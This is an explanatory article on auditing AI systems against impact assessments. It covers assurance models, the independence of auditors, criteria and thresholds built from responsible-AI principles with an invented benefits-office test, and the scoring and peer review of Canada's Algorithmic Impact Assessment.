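# Auditing AI systems under impact assessments: who audits, and against what criteria

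## Impact assessments, audits and who carries them out

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a reasoned conclusion that others can rely on. Many laws and company policies pair audits with impact assessments, which are structured accounts of whom an AI system could affect, how, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. The organisation that builds or uses the system usually writes the assessment itself, so outsiders have reason to want someone else to check it.

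The international standard ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO, 2025) gives guidance on AI impact assessments. An organisation that follows it describes the system's purpose, its intended and unintended uses, the data and models it contains, and the places and languages in which it will operate. The organisation then identifies the people the system directly affects, sets out benefits and harms (including harms from failures and foreseeable misuse), and records what it will do about them. The guidance also covers who approves the assessment and how to review it later.

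Suppose a hospital uses software to rank patients waiting for a scan. Its impact assessment might state that the ranking is equally accurate for men and women, that patients who speak little English could be ranked too low, and that a nurse will look at every patient in the bottom tenth before the list becomes final. An auditor has to check whether the assessment is correct and whether the nurse's review works. The ranking may be less accurate for women, or the hospital may have overlooked a group of patients. The nurse may look at every patient as promised but have only forty seconds for each and never change a ranking, in which case the review protects nobody.

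To answer such questions, the auditor needs evaluations, which are tests or measurements of what a system does, such as a comparison of the software's error rates for men and women. An evaluation becomes audit evidence when someone judges its result against a criterion, a statement specific enough that an auditor can find it met or not met, and draws a conclusion. Much audit evidence involves no software testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as an examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and an auditor would find the nurse's forty seconds in the records or through an interview.

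Writers on AI disagree about how much a check must include to count as an audit. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four UK regulators, used the word in 2022 for almost any assessment of an algorithmic system, from reading governance documents to inspecting code. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published AI audits, is much stricter, requiring an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and an examination of the whole system's risks. But the forum also wrote in *Auditing algorithms* that an audit without commonly agreed standards can give only advice, not assurance, which is the confidence that one person's checking gives someone else.

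### The parties to an audit and its parts

Accountants have worked on assurance for longer than people in AI have, and they use a three-party model. *Three-party relationship*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes a responsible party (the auditee, whose system or practices are examined), a practitioner (the auditor) and users (those who rely on the result). Either the auditee or the users may hire the auditor.

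The intended readers of an audit report are easily left vague. This causes trouble because a regulator, another hospital thinking of buying the ranking software, and a patient on the list would each want the auditor to examine something different. Under ICAEW's guidance, when an auditee plans to publish the report, an auditor should accept the work only if a typical reader can be identified, because otherwise the auditor may be unable to judge which criteria are suitable.

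All three parties can belong to the same organisation. ICAEW's *The five elements* gives the example of managers who are responsible for an operation and a board that relies on the report about it. However, the report must have at least one intended reader other than the party responsible for the work. An engineer who tests her own model only for her own information has therefore evaluated it but has not provided assurance.

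An audit has five parts: subject, criteria, evidence, conclusion and report. The subject has to be something the auditor can identify and measure consistently, such as the version of the ranking software that the hospital ran in March. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) lists published standards, the organisation's own policies, and laws and regulations among the possible sources of criteria. ICAEW asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Neutrality needs close scrutiny when an auditee has written its own criteria, since it can write ones that it already meets. A word such as "fairness", taken from a published list of responsible-AI principles, is not specific enough to be a criterion on its own, because two honest auditors could reach opposite findings on it.

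Evidence is what the auditor gathers to decide whether the criteria are met. The conclusion is the auditor's judgement based on that evidence, and the report sets out what the auditor examined, how, and with what result. An auditee may restrict access, leaving the auditor with too little evidence. ICAEW's *Qualifications in assurance reporting* says this is not a valid reason to switch to a less demanding kind of engagement partway through. Brundage and colleagues go further for AI companies and want the auditor to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

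Accountants recognise two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited, which describe how demanding an engagement is. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* explains that for reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The conclusion then takes a positive form: in the auditor's opinion, the claim is reasonably stated. For limited assurance, the auditor runs fewer tests or takes smaller samples, and reports instead that "nothing came to our attention" that indicates the claim is materially wrong. Neither level provides certainty, but limited assurance is a good deal weaker because an auditor who examines less will also notice less. A lay reader could easily miss this difference between the two conclusions.

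Limited assurance works reasonably well for a listed company's half-year accounts, because the same auditor has recently done the full annual audit and the figures come from double-entry bookkeeping. ICAEW contrasts this with a carbon footprint that one employee has worked out on a spreadsheet. Most AI systems are probably closer to the carbon footprint, because the criteria are new, the records are patchy, and there may be no earlier year to compare. "Limited" can then mean anything from a fairly thorough review to a light one, and readers have to check the description of the work to find out which. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. At the lowest level, the auditor typically tests one system for a few weeks and takes the company's statements largely at face value.

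### Who audits

In practice, seven kinds of auditor examine AI systems, and they differ most in who chooses them, who pays them and what they are allowed to see.

| Auditor | Who chooses them | Who pays | Usual access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | The auditee's managers or board | The auditee | Potentially everything, subject to management |
| Consultant | Usually the auditee, sometimes a customer | Whoever hires them | What the contract grants |
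| Accounting firm | Usually the auditee, sometimes because a law demands an audit | Usually the auditee | What the contract grants, plus formal statements from management |
| Certification body | The auditee | The auditee | The documents, records and staff relevant to the standard |
| Public audit office | The law | The public budget | Government records, by legal right |
| Regulator | The law | Public funds or industry fees | What its legal powers let it demand |
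| Researcher or journalist | Themselves | A university, a funder or a newsroom | The public product, and data that its users donate |

Auditors often classify audits as first-, second- or third-party. In the usual terminology, an organisation carries out a first-party audit on itself, a customer or partner carries out a second-party audit, and an outside body with no stake in the result carries out a third-party audit. However, Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, counts any audit that a company commissions from a separate organisation as second-party, citing the civil rights audit that Meta commissioned of its own platform in 2020. Many hired firms would call the same arrangement third-party, so the contract is a better guide than the label to the auditor's relationship with the company.

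Sources disagree about whether an internal team can audit at all. *Impact Matters!* (2026), which presents a method for auditing AI projects, borrows a definition that begins "any independent assessment" but still allows for audits from inside the organisation. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) says this depends on how much power and independence the internal unit has, and prefers the word "evaluation" when a product team checks its own product. Brundage and colleagues hold that internal audit alone is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on the use of AI by US agencies, recommends audit units inside each agency but warns that they may share the blind spots of the teams they review. It therefore also recommends outside checks by the Government Accountability Office and inspectors general.

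Consultants, accounting firms and certification bodies sell AI assurance services. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and judged the quality of their services to be unclear. One of them, the British Standards Institution, offers to examine an AI system's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that it performs as intended. A buyer who cannot judge such an offer would normally look for accreditation, a supervising body's formal recognition that a certifier or tester is competent and impartial. Accreditation is still limited for AI. The government found in September 2025 that none of the existing certificates of skill in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

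Public bodies can audit a system without its owner's consent, and their powers can give them access to its inner workings. Australia's competition regulator inspected the algorithms of the hotel-booking site Trivago and found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. The DRCF paper describes this case and another in which the *Wall Street Journal* had to test a system from the outside. In 2021 its reporters set up 100 automated accounts to watch TikTok videos, and used the videos TikTok recommended to infer what its algorithm had learned about each account.

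The reporters had black-box access, meaning they could observe the system's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal parameters, its source code and the way its developer trained it. Uninvited auditors rarely get white-box access, and they have even black-box access only as long as developers allow it. Developers decide who may use their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, and researchers who probe a model risk losing their access or receiving legal threats.

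### Independence and competence

An auditor is independent if it has no financial, business, employment or other ties that could bias its conclusion. It is competent if it has the technical, legal and auditing skills the audit requires. Outsiders can seldom observe either quality directly, but they can ask blunt questions about both.

A fee that depends on a good result disqualifies an auditor. Brundage and colleagues add that a flat fee does not guarantee independence either, because the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. They note that rules in other fields treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies about 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that specializes in frontier developers would find it hard to stay below that threshold because there are so few developers to audit. Philanthropists have covered some of the cost of independent assessments of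 general-purpose AI. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls that money unpredictable and proposes that the companies pay into a common fund, which would at least make each auditor less dependent on a single client.

An audit's reliability depends partly on who sets its scope. An auditor's findings can all be correct and still mislead if the auditee submitted its safest system and withheld a riskier one. Who may publish the findings matters just as much. According to Brundage and colleagues, when an assessment involves non-public information, AI developers can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication, usually under contracts that the public never sees. A favourable report is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because an unfavourable one might not have been published.

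A firm that advises the hospital on how nurses should check the ranking, and later audits those checks, is reviewing its own work. Accountants call this a self-review threat. ICAEW lets practitioners carry out a readiness review before an audit but expects them not to design or implement the controls. It also warns of a familiarity threat when the same senior people work with one client for years.

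The UK government expects assurance staff to need a combination of skills, including machine learning, law, AI governance and standards, and reports that firms struggle to find people with the full range. One remedy is to bring together people from several organisations, with a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole audit.

It can be hard to find auditors who are both independent and competent. The people who know a system best are often those who built it or work for its owner, and someone with no ties to the company may not know where to look. According to Brundage and colleagues, insiders have access that outsiders mostly lack, but outsiders have the credibility. Many experts on frontier AI also own shares in frontier AI companies, and excluding them all might leave too few qualified auditors. Under a proposed compromise, the lead auditor would hold no direct stake in the audited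 company, everyone else on the team would disclose theirs, and people who recently left a developer could work on narrow technical questions without leading. This seems workable, though the lead auditor would still rely on colleagues whose conflicts of interest had been disclosed but not removed.

The conflict is only partial. Groves reports that independent auditors tend to produce better evaluations than internal teams, so inside knowledge evidently does not fully make up for a lack of independence. The obstacle Groves stresses for outsiders is access to data, which a law or a contract can improve.

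Even an audit by an independent, skilled auditor with full access does not by itself help the hospital's patients. Diakopoulos argues that an audit produces information, and that accountability depends on whether regulators, courts, customers or citizen groups understand and use it. Groves likewise calls audits necessary but insufficient, since a developer may read the findings without fixing the product or compensating anyone. People the DRCF consulted had seen this happen, particularly where those affected had no means of redress. Some of the forum's members have audited algorithms in formal cases and then taken enforcement action, which newspapers and hired consultants have no power to do.

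## From a list of principles to an audit test: a worked example

Auditors who need something more specific than "fairness" usually start from a responsible-AI taxonomy, an ordered list of the qualities an AI system should have. Three well-known taxonomies come from the OECD, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and an expert group that advised the European Commission.

### Three lists

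The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018. In 2020 the group published *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI), which turns seven requirements into questions that an organisation answers about its own system. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* counts 63 questions and warns that yes-or-no answers alone are not enough to judge a system.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is shorter, with five principles, and addresses governments as well as companies. In 2024 the member countries revised it, partly to say that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

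NIST names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). Validity and reliability form the base for the others, while accountability and transparency relate to all of them. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (SI stands for "super intelligence"). The draft keeps the four activities of version 1.0 (govern, map, measure and manage), but version 1.0 remains the settled version until NIST adopts a final text. NIST's planned profile for operators of critical infrastructure, outlined in April 2026, also uses the characteristics from version 1.0.

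| Theme | ALTAI | OECD principles | NIST characteristics (version 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Human agency and oversight | Part of the human rights principle; override comes under robustness | No characteristic of its own |
| Robustness and safety | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Part of the human rights principle | Privacy-enhanced |
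| Transparency | Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Part of the human rights principle | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Society and environment | Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No characteristic of its own |
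| Accountability | Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |

All three lists cover robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability, and they differ mainly in how they group these topics. But human oversight comes first in ALTAI, falls under a broader principle in the OECD's list, and has no heading among NIST's seven characteristics, so an auditor who worked down NIST's headings could miss it.

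None of the lists sets a pass mark. The expert group asks whether the people who oversee a system have had specific training, but not how much they need or whether it worked. It also asks whether the organisation has defined its own risk metrics and risk levels, and it does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. The OECD text relies on qualifiers, calling for safeguards "appropriate to the context" and systems that do not pose "unreasonable" risks. NIST tells organisations to balance the characteristics against one another, since a system can be highly secure and still unfair.

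A web version of ALTAI does produce scores. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* describes a team that used it to assess its own industrial system. The system scored lower on human oversight than on most of the other requirements, yet the tool generated no recommendations for improving oversight. Because the score had no threshold, the team could learn very little from it about whether to change anything.

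The lists of principles don't give numbers because they cover hospital software, chatbots and factory robots at once, and no single number would suit all of those. Someone else has to supply the numbers for each system.

### Writing a criterion

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out a method for doing this, called the criterion audit. An independent auditor uses public criteria to decide whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other set of norms. The auditor must be able to verify or observe whether the system meets each criterion, and the system complies only if it meets all of them.

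The audit has five steps. First, the auditor learns how the system works through a questionnaire or interviews. The auditee then submits documents meant to show that it meets the criteria. The auditor checks whether the documents are truthful, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes a report with a result for each criterion, and finally issues a certificate recording the outcome.

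The paper's sample criteria, written for New York City's law on hiring software, include three on governance. The auditee must have someone accountable for the risk of bias, define that person's duties clearly, and provide evidence that the person carries them out. An organisation chart and a job description would largely satisfy the first two criteria, but evidence that the person did the work is harder to produce and much more informative.

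Under this method, an auditor can gather evidence through direct assessment, by testing the system or speaking to the people it affects, or through indirect verification, by judging the quality of testing done by the auditee. Indirect verification is cheaper for an organisation with dozens of systems and an internal audit team, but *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* acknowledges that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping.

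*Checklist for AI Auditing*, which Galdon Clavell wrote for the European Data Protection Board, is a more detailed source of questions. The board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published the checklist without adopting it as an official position. The auditor starts with a model card, a summary of the system's purpose, data and performance. A system map then follows a case from its entry into the workflow to the final decision and its use. The auditor looks for bias at each stage, including automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine recommends.

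Many of the checklist's questions are about whether something exists on paper. On human oversight, for example, Galdon Clavell asks whether the organisation has implemented and documented a procedure to ensure human intervention in decisions. Other questions are closer to measurements, such as whether the organisation knows its false positive and false negative rates, or has set an error threshold, though the organisation still has to choose that threshold itself.

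### An invented benefits office

This example and its figures are invented. A city benefits office uses software that reads each application for housing support and recommends granting, reducing or refusing the support. A caseworker accepts the recommendation or changes it. In its impact assessment, the office lists human oversight as a principle and claims that staff review every recommendation.

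The expert group describes three arrangements under this principle. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision. A human on the loop can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation. A human in command oversees the system's wider effects and can decide not to use it at all. The office's claim concerns a human in the loop. It is specific enough to check, but it describes an activity rather than a result. Staff could satisfy it by looking at every case and changing none, as the hospital's nurse might.

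Applicants need the review to stop wrong decisions, so the criterion is that staff catch at least 80% of wrong recommendations. The auditor has to define these terms before collecting any data. A recommendation is wrong if it contradicts the benefit rules on the facts in the file and two senior caseworkers from another city independently agree that it does. Staff catch it if they change it or refer it to a supervisor before the decision takes effect. Noting a doubt in the file does not count. "Staff" means everyone who decides cases during the test, so the office cannot choose only its best people.

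The auditor first checks the paperwork. The office has a written review procedure, a training certificate for every caseworker, and a log in which a named person signed off on each recommendation in the past year. The office therefore passes when judged against its claim as written.

The auditor then takes 200 closed cases, changes the identifying details and attaches a wrong recommendation to each. In some, the software appears to have misread an income. In others, it appears to have overlooked a child or applied the rule for a different type of tenancy. Over six months, these files go into the ordinary queue among about 5,000 real ones. Staff know that the office sometimes runs such tests, but not when, and no real applicant's money depends on the planted files. The evidence is the list of planted errors, the caseworkers' decisions and the system's logs.

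Staff catch 124 of the 200, or 62%. Another 200 files would have given a slightly different figure, so the auditor calculates a 95% confidence interval. With p as the share caught and n as the number of planted errors, the usual approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/200) ≈ 0.62 ± 0.07,

which gives a range of about 55% to 69%. The whole range lies below 80%, so the finding is that the office does not meet the criterion.

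The formula treats the 200 files as independent, which they probably are not, because some caseworkers are more careful than others. Suppose ten caseworkers each handled twenty planted files and their catch rates differed moderately (a correlation of 0.1 between files handled by the same person). The interval would widen to roughly 51% to 73%, and the office would still fail.

Other results would have been less clear. With 200 planted errors, the simple interval includes 80% whenever staff catch between 148 and 169 of them. The auditor therefore has to decide before the test which side must prove its case. If the office must show that it meets the criterion, it needs at least 170 catches. If the auditor must show that the office does not meet it, the office needs only 148 to avoid failing. A smaller test makes this problem worse. If the auditor had planted 20 errors and staff had caught 13,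 the result would have been compatible with both a bad office and an acceptable one.

The remedy depends on why staff missed the 76 errors. The logs might show that most misses came late in the day, or that caseworkers rarely opened the payslips. The office could cut the number of files per shift, or have caseworkers record their own view before they see the software's output. It should also review real decisions from the past year, since staff who missed planted errors have presumably missed real ones too, and some of the affected applicants are owed money.

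People disagree about how far the auditor should help with this. Galdon Clavell writes that algorithmic auditors, unlike financial ones, propose solutions and monitor whether the organisation carries them out. Accountants would see that as a self-review threat. A reasonable compromise is for the auditor to report the pattern of misses and let the office choose the remedy.

For the re-test, the auditor plants new errors of the same kinds and keeps the 80% threshold. A sample of 200 may now be too small, because staff who had improved to a true catch rate of 85% would have only about an even chance of reaching the 170 catches needed for a clear pass. Galdon Clavell wants the public audit report to propose the timing and metrics of follow-up audits, which at least makes it harder for an office to switch to an easier test.

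### Whether the test measures oversight

A test is valid if it measures what the principle means. The benefits office's catch rate is a plausible measure of one part of human oversight, but a high rate could be misleading. A caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch all 200 errors but also reject every correct recommendation. The auditor should therefore also count how often staff overturn correct recommendations and set a limit, perhaps 5%. The expert group similarly says that accuracy may not be the right metric for every application, and suggests monitoring false positives and false negatives as well.

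The planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. A misread income stands out if the payslip is in the file, but everybody, including the auditor, might miss a subtle misreading of the tenancy rules. The auditor could check for this by comparing the planted errors with those that appeals have exposed. Some decisions also have no agreed right answer, such as whether an applicant had a good reason for missing an appointment. If the two senior caseworkers disagree about such a file, the auditor has to leave it out, so the test covers only clear-cut decisions.

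How many people are harmed depends on how often the software errs as well as on the catch rate. Suppose the software makes 10,000 recommendations a year and 5% are wrong. Staff who catch 80% of the errors let 100 wrong decisions through, and staff who catch 62% let through 190. If only 1% of the recommendations were wrong, staff who caught 62% would let through 38. An office with better software and weaker reviewers could therefore fail this criterion while wronging fewer applicants than an office that passed. For applicants, the number of wrong decisions that reach them is probably the better measure, though it would not measure oversight.

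*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* uses a hiring example to show how an auditor can discover that a measure is wrong. A company's risk assessment finds that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results. The auditor who reads this should tell the colleague checking the bias statistics, because a calculation that ignores page position may miss how the software disadvantages people. In the benefits office, interviews might show that caseworkers need a manager's permission to refuse a recommendation. Staff might then notice far more errors than they stop, and more training in spotting errors would not help.

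Even a perfect catch rate would not cover the human in command, because oversight also includes deciding whether the city should use software for housing support at all, and planted files cannot settle that question. Galdon Clavell acknowledges that any audit has this limit, because the auditor examines a system that already exists and the method does not prompt anyone to ask whether it should exist.

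### Testing other principles

The same steps apply to other principles, with varying success. The criteria and thresholds in this table are invented and continue the benefits office example.

| Item | Claim | Criterion | Test | What resists a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The office deletes applicants' data after two years | No record is older than two years | Search a random sample of live records and backups | Whether the office needed the data at all |
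| Robustness | The software copes with incomplete files | With one field missing, it gives the right recommendation or refers the file to a person in 95% of cases | Remove fields from 1,000 old files and run them again | Failures that nobody has thought of |
| Transparency | Applicants can understand a refusal | After reading the letter, 80% of applicants can give the main reason and say how to challenge it | Interview 150 recent applicants | Whether the stated reason was the real one |
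| Redress | Anyone can have a person reconsider a decision | A caseworker new to the file decides 95% of appeals within 30 days | Follow a sample of appeals from filing to payment | Whether the outcome is just, and why some people never appeal |

The threshold for privacy is zero records kept too long, and a sample cannot prove that the office meets it. If the auditor checks 300 randomly chosen records and finds none that are too old, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of all records are too old. Searching the whole database would be a better test of deletion. For necessity, the auditor can only judge whether the office has good reasons for collecting the data.

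A finding of robustness depends on what the auditor tests. Missing fields are an ordinary problem, but an attacker might also corrupt the training data or craft an application to fool the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft NIST taxonomy, sorts such attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An auditor could use it to list the attacks the test covered, since "robust" means very little without such a list.

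Transparency is partly testable. The auditor can try to trace fifty decisions back to the data and model version behind them, and require that all fifty be traceable. The auditor can also interview applicants to find out whether they understood their letters. But an applicant can understand an explanation that is false, and the expert group accepts that, for some models, nobody can explain why the model produced a particular output.

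An office that decides every appeal on time may still offer poor redress if few people appeal because the form is hard to find. The auditor should therefore also look for people who had grounds to appeal and did not.

Fairness would need a longer row. The office could compare error rates between groups, or how often each group receives support. New York City requires the second kind of comparison, expressed as a ratio, for hiring software. The two measures can conflict, as Amsterdam found with its welfare-fraud model. The expert group asks whether the organisation considered other definitions of fairness before choosing one, and whether it consulted the affected communities.

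Collecting evidence is easier than testing it. For health care, *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* matches ALTAI's requirements with evidence such as penetration-test reports, encryption procedures and on-screen controls for overruling the software. This evidence is useful, but a penetration-test report shows that someone attacked the system, and an auditor still needs to know which attacks succeeded and what level of success would make the system fail the audit.

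### Who sets the threshold

The benefits office knows its own caseload, so it has some claim to set the 80% figure itself, but it also has an incentive to choose one that is easier to meet, such as 60%. Letting the auditor choose is not much safer while auditors compete for clients. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* warns of opinion shopping, in which an organisation looks for the auditor most likely to pass it, and says that little currently prevents auditors from making their audits easy.

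Standards bodies can take the choice away from both, although the same paper reports concern that companies will shape the standards to suit themselves. A regulator has more authority and can demand more when the stakes are higher. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI. It covers human-in-the-loop controls and testing, and OCC (2026) includes an example of how to sort systems into risk tiers. But a regulator that supervises hundreds of organisations will know less than the benefits office about how to recognise a wrong housing decision.

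Separating the technical questions behind the threshold from the political one resolves most of this disagreement. The auditor should decide how to plant errors, how many to plant and how to calculate the interval. The political question is how many wrong refusals a city may tolerate in a year. At 80%, the invented office would still let through 100 wrong decisions, some of which could leave a family without a home. Elected officials or a regulator should set the limit after hearing from applicants and publish it before the test, though the office could always aim for a stricter one.

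### What a threshold leaves out

Some critics distrust all thresholds because they think a measurable criterion gradually replaces the principle it was supposed to serve. Once an office has to catch 80% of planted errors, they argue, its managers will train staff to catch planted errors, and work the audit doesn't measure will get less attention. Caseworkers might stop phoning applicants to clear up a confusing file, because a call takes ten minutes and doesn't improve the test score.

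*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* points out that New York's law explicitly requires only a statistical analysis, although most scholars consider a purely mathematical view of bias inadequate. The paper therefore adds criteria on governance and risk assessment, which the law does not mention.

The usual reply is that nobody can fail a vague criterion. If the invented audit had required only "meaningful human oversight", the office would have produced its procedure, certificates and log, and the auditor would have had little basis for objecting. Nobody would have discovered that staff missed 38% of errors. The reply seems clearly stronger here, because the applicants were already losing out before anyone introduced a number.

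Not every criterion needs a number. Most of the sample criteria in the criterion-audit paper have none, and an auditee can still fail them. The auditor of the benefits office could require that caseworkers be able to overturn a recommendation without a manager's approval, or that the office have compared the software with at least one alternative and recorded why it rejected the alternative. Each requirement is either met or not, and both cover parts of oversight that the catch rate doesn't measure.

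The critics' argument is strongest against an audit with a single measure. Adding criteria like these weakens the argument but does not remove it, since each extra criterion takes time and staff will still learn what auditors look for. Changing the planted errors from year to year would make the test harder to game. The auditor can at least list in the report the parts of oversight that nobody tested, such as whether caseworkers listen to applicants, so that readers do not mistake a pass on the catch rate for a pass on the whole principle.

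## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment and its peer reviews

Canadian federal departments score the risk of their own automated systems, and the score determines how much outside checking each system gets. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets these rules. It covers systems that make administrative decisions, meaning decisions that affect people's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a work permit. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that this includes software that only supports an officer's decision. New systems have had to comply since April 2020.

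If the invented benefits office were federal, it would have to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) before its software went into use. The AIA is an online questionnaire that the office would answer about its own system, and a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, would be responsible for the answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official description of the current version, recommends that a team from several disciplines complete the questionnaire. The team does this at the start of design and again before launch, and the department publishes the later version. Departments should have documents ready to support their answers, but they have to produce them only if asked.

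### How the points add up

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps the department takes to reduce the risk.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Sample topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, vulnerable clients |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, who developed it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs |
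| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Rights, health, income, reversibility |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification |
| Mitigation: consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom the department consulted, and when |
| Mitigation: other measures | 37 | 67 | Data quality, audit trails, recourse, privacy |

The points from the six risk areas add up to the raw impact score, which can reach 169. Data carries slightly more weight than impact on people. One odd result is that a system with every available point for impact and for the kind of decision would have only 60 points, or 36% of the maximum, and would need at least 27 more from the other areas to count as high-impact.

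A good mitigation score lowers the result. With R as the raw impact score and M as the mitigation score, the current score C is

C = R, if M is less than 80% of the maximum of 77

C = 0.85 × R, if M is 80% of the maximum or more.

The impact level depends on C as a percentage of 169. Level I (little or no impact) runs from 0% to 25%, level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%. The bands use whole percentages, so the level of a system at 50.5% depends on rounding.

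Suppose a federal department plans to use software that recommends whether to grant a disability benefit, and the department's answers produce a raw score of 93, or 55%. To get the deduction, it needs at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, which means 62. With 62, the current score is 0.85 × 93 = 79.05, or about 47%, and the system is at level II. With 61, perhaps because the department held one fewer consultation, there is no deduction and the system stays at level III.

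The same can happen to any system with a raw score between 87 and 99. The deduction also moves systems with raw scores between 44 and 49 from level II to level I. The directive requires no peer review at level I, so no outsider has to check the department's own account of the safeguards that earned the deduction.

Ignorance can also lower the score. The secretariat tells departments that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the fewest points. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on risk questions, it means a department that has never investigated a risk can score lower than one that looked and found it.

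An older version of the Government of Canada's online *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* invites users to run it as often as they need and displays the score. This helps teams that want to design a safer system, but it also makes it easy to find out which answers would lower a system's impact level.

### Duties at each level

The table below lists the directive's duties as worded in April 2023. The government amended the directive in June 2025, but its current guidance keeps the same minimum number of peer reviewers at each level.

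| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published details of how the system works, its training data and any reviews | As level III |
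| Explanation | A general explanation on a website | An individual explanation of every refusal | As level II | As level II |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Continuity plans in case the system fails | None | None | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

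From level II upwards, departments must also analyse how the system affects people of different genders and other identity groups. At every level, they must publish the AIA, set up tests for unintended bias before launch and monitor the results afterwards. But the directive sets no maximum error rate or bias threshold, so a department can comply by testing without having to reach any particular result.

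When the invented disability software drops from level III to level II, it still needs one peer reviewer, and applicants still get an explanation if the department refuses them. But the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision, nor does it need the continuity plans, the training courses, the extra published details or the deputy head's approval. For applicants, losing the right to a human decision is surely the most serious of these changes.

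A draft of the 2025 amendment, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have narrowed this gap. It would have let people override the system at levels I and II, and required even level I systems to carry a notice and have an assistant deputy minister's approval. Departments would also have had to record complaints and human overrides and use them to find problems. The draft still required a person to make the final decision only at levels III and IV. The government's timeline, *Progress on AI in government*, describes the adopted amendment only in general terms, as bringing more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring.

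### Who reviews, and for whom

Peer review is the main outside check on the answers. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, first published in January 2025, a qualified reviewer normally has at least five years of relevant work experience, though a department may accept a mix of education and experience instead. Reviewers can be public servants, academics, researchers from civil society organisations, outside contractors or members of an advisory board that the secretariat designates.

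The department chooses the reviewer, draws up the agreement and decides whether any conflict of interest is acceptable. Reviewers have to disclose earlier work on the system, ties to the department and payment for the review. If the department cannot mitigate a conflict, it and the reviewer should not sign an agreement. An engineer who had helped the supplier build the software would therefore have a conflict to declare, but neither the guide nor the 2023 directive bans suppliers outright. The guide describes choosing a reviewer from outside the department as good practice, not a requirement. It also warns that departments that review each other's systems may look biased.

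The reviewer starts by checking the AIA's answers against the available evidence and confirming the impact level. If some answers look wrong, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with them. The rest of the review covers data quality, fairness, privacy, security, the model, governance and readiness for use. The reviewer should have access to the model where possible, but doesn't always have to reproduce its outputs. A review can therefore consist largely of reading documents that the department supplied. The Government of Canada's *Peer Review Report Template* also leaves the report's background section to the department.

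The peer review comes closest to an audit when the reviewer checks the impact level, because the scoring rules supply a criterion and the reviewer must state in the report whether the level is right. The reviewer has much less guidance on fairness, because the guide calls for evidence of bias testing but sets no limit on how much bias is acceptable.

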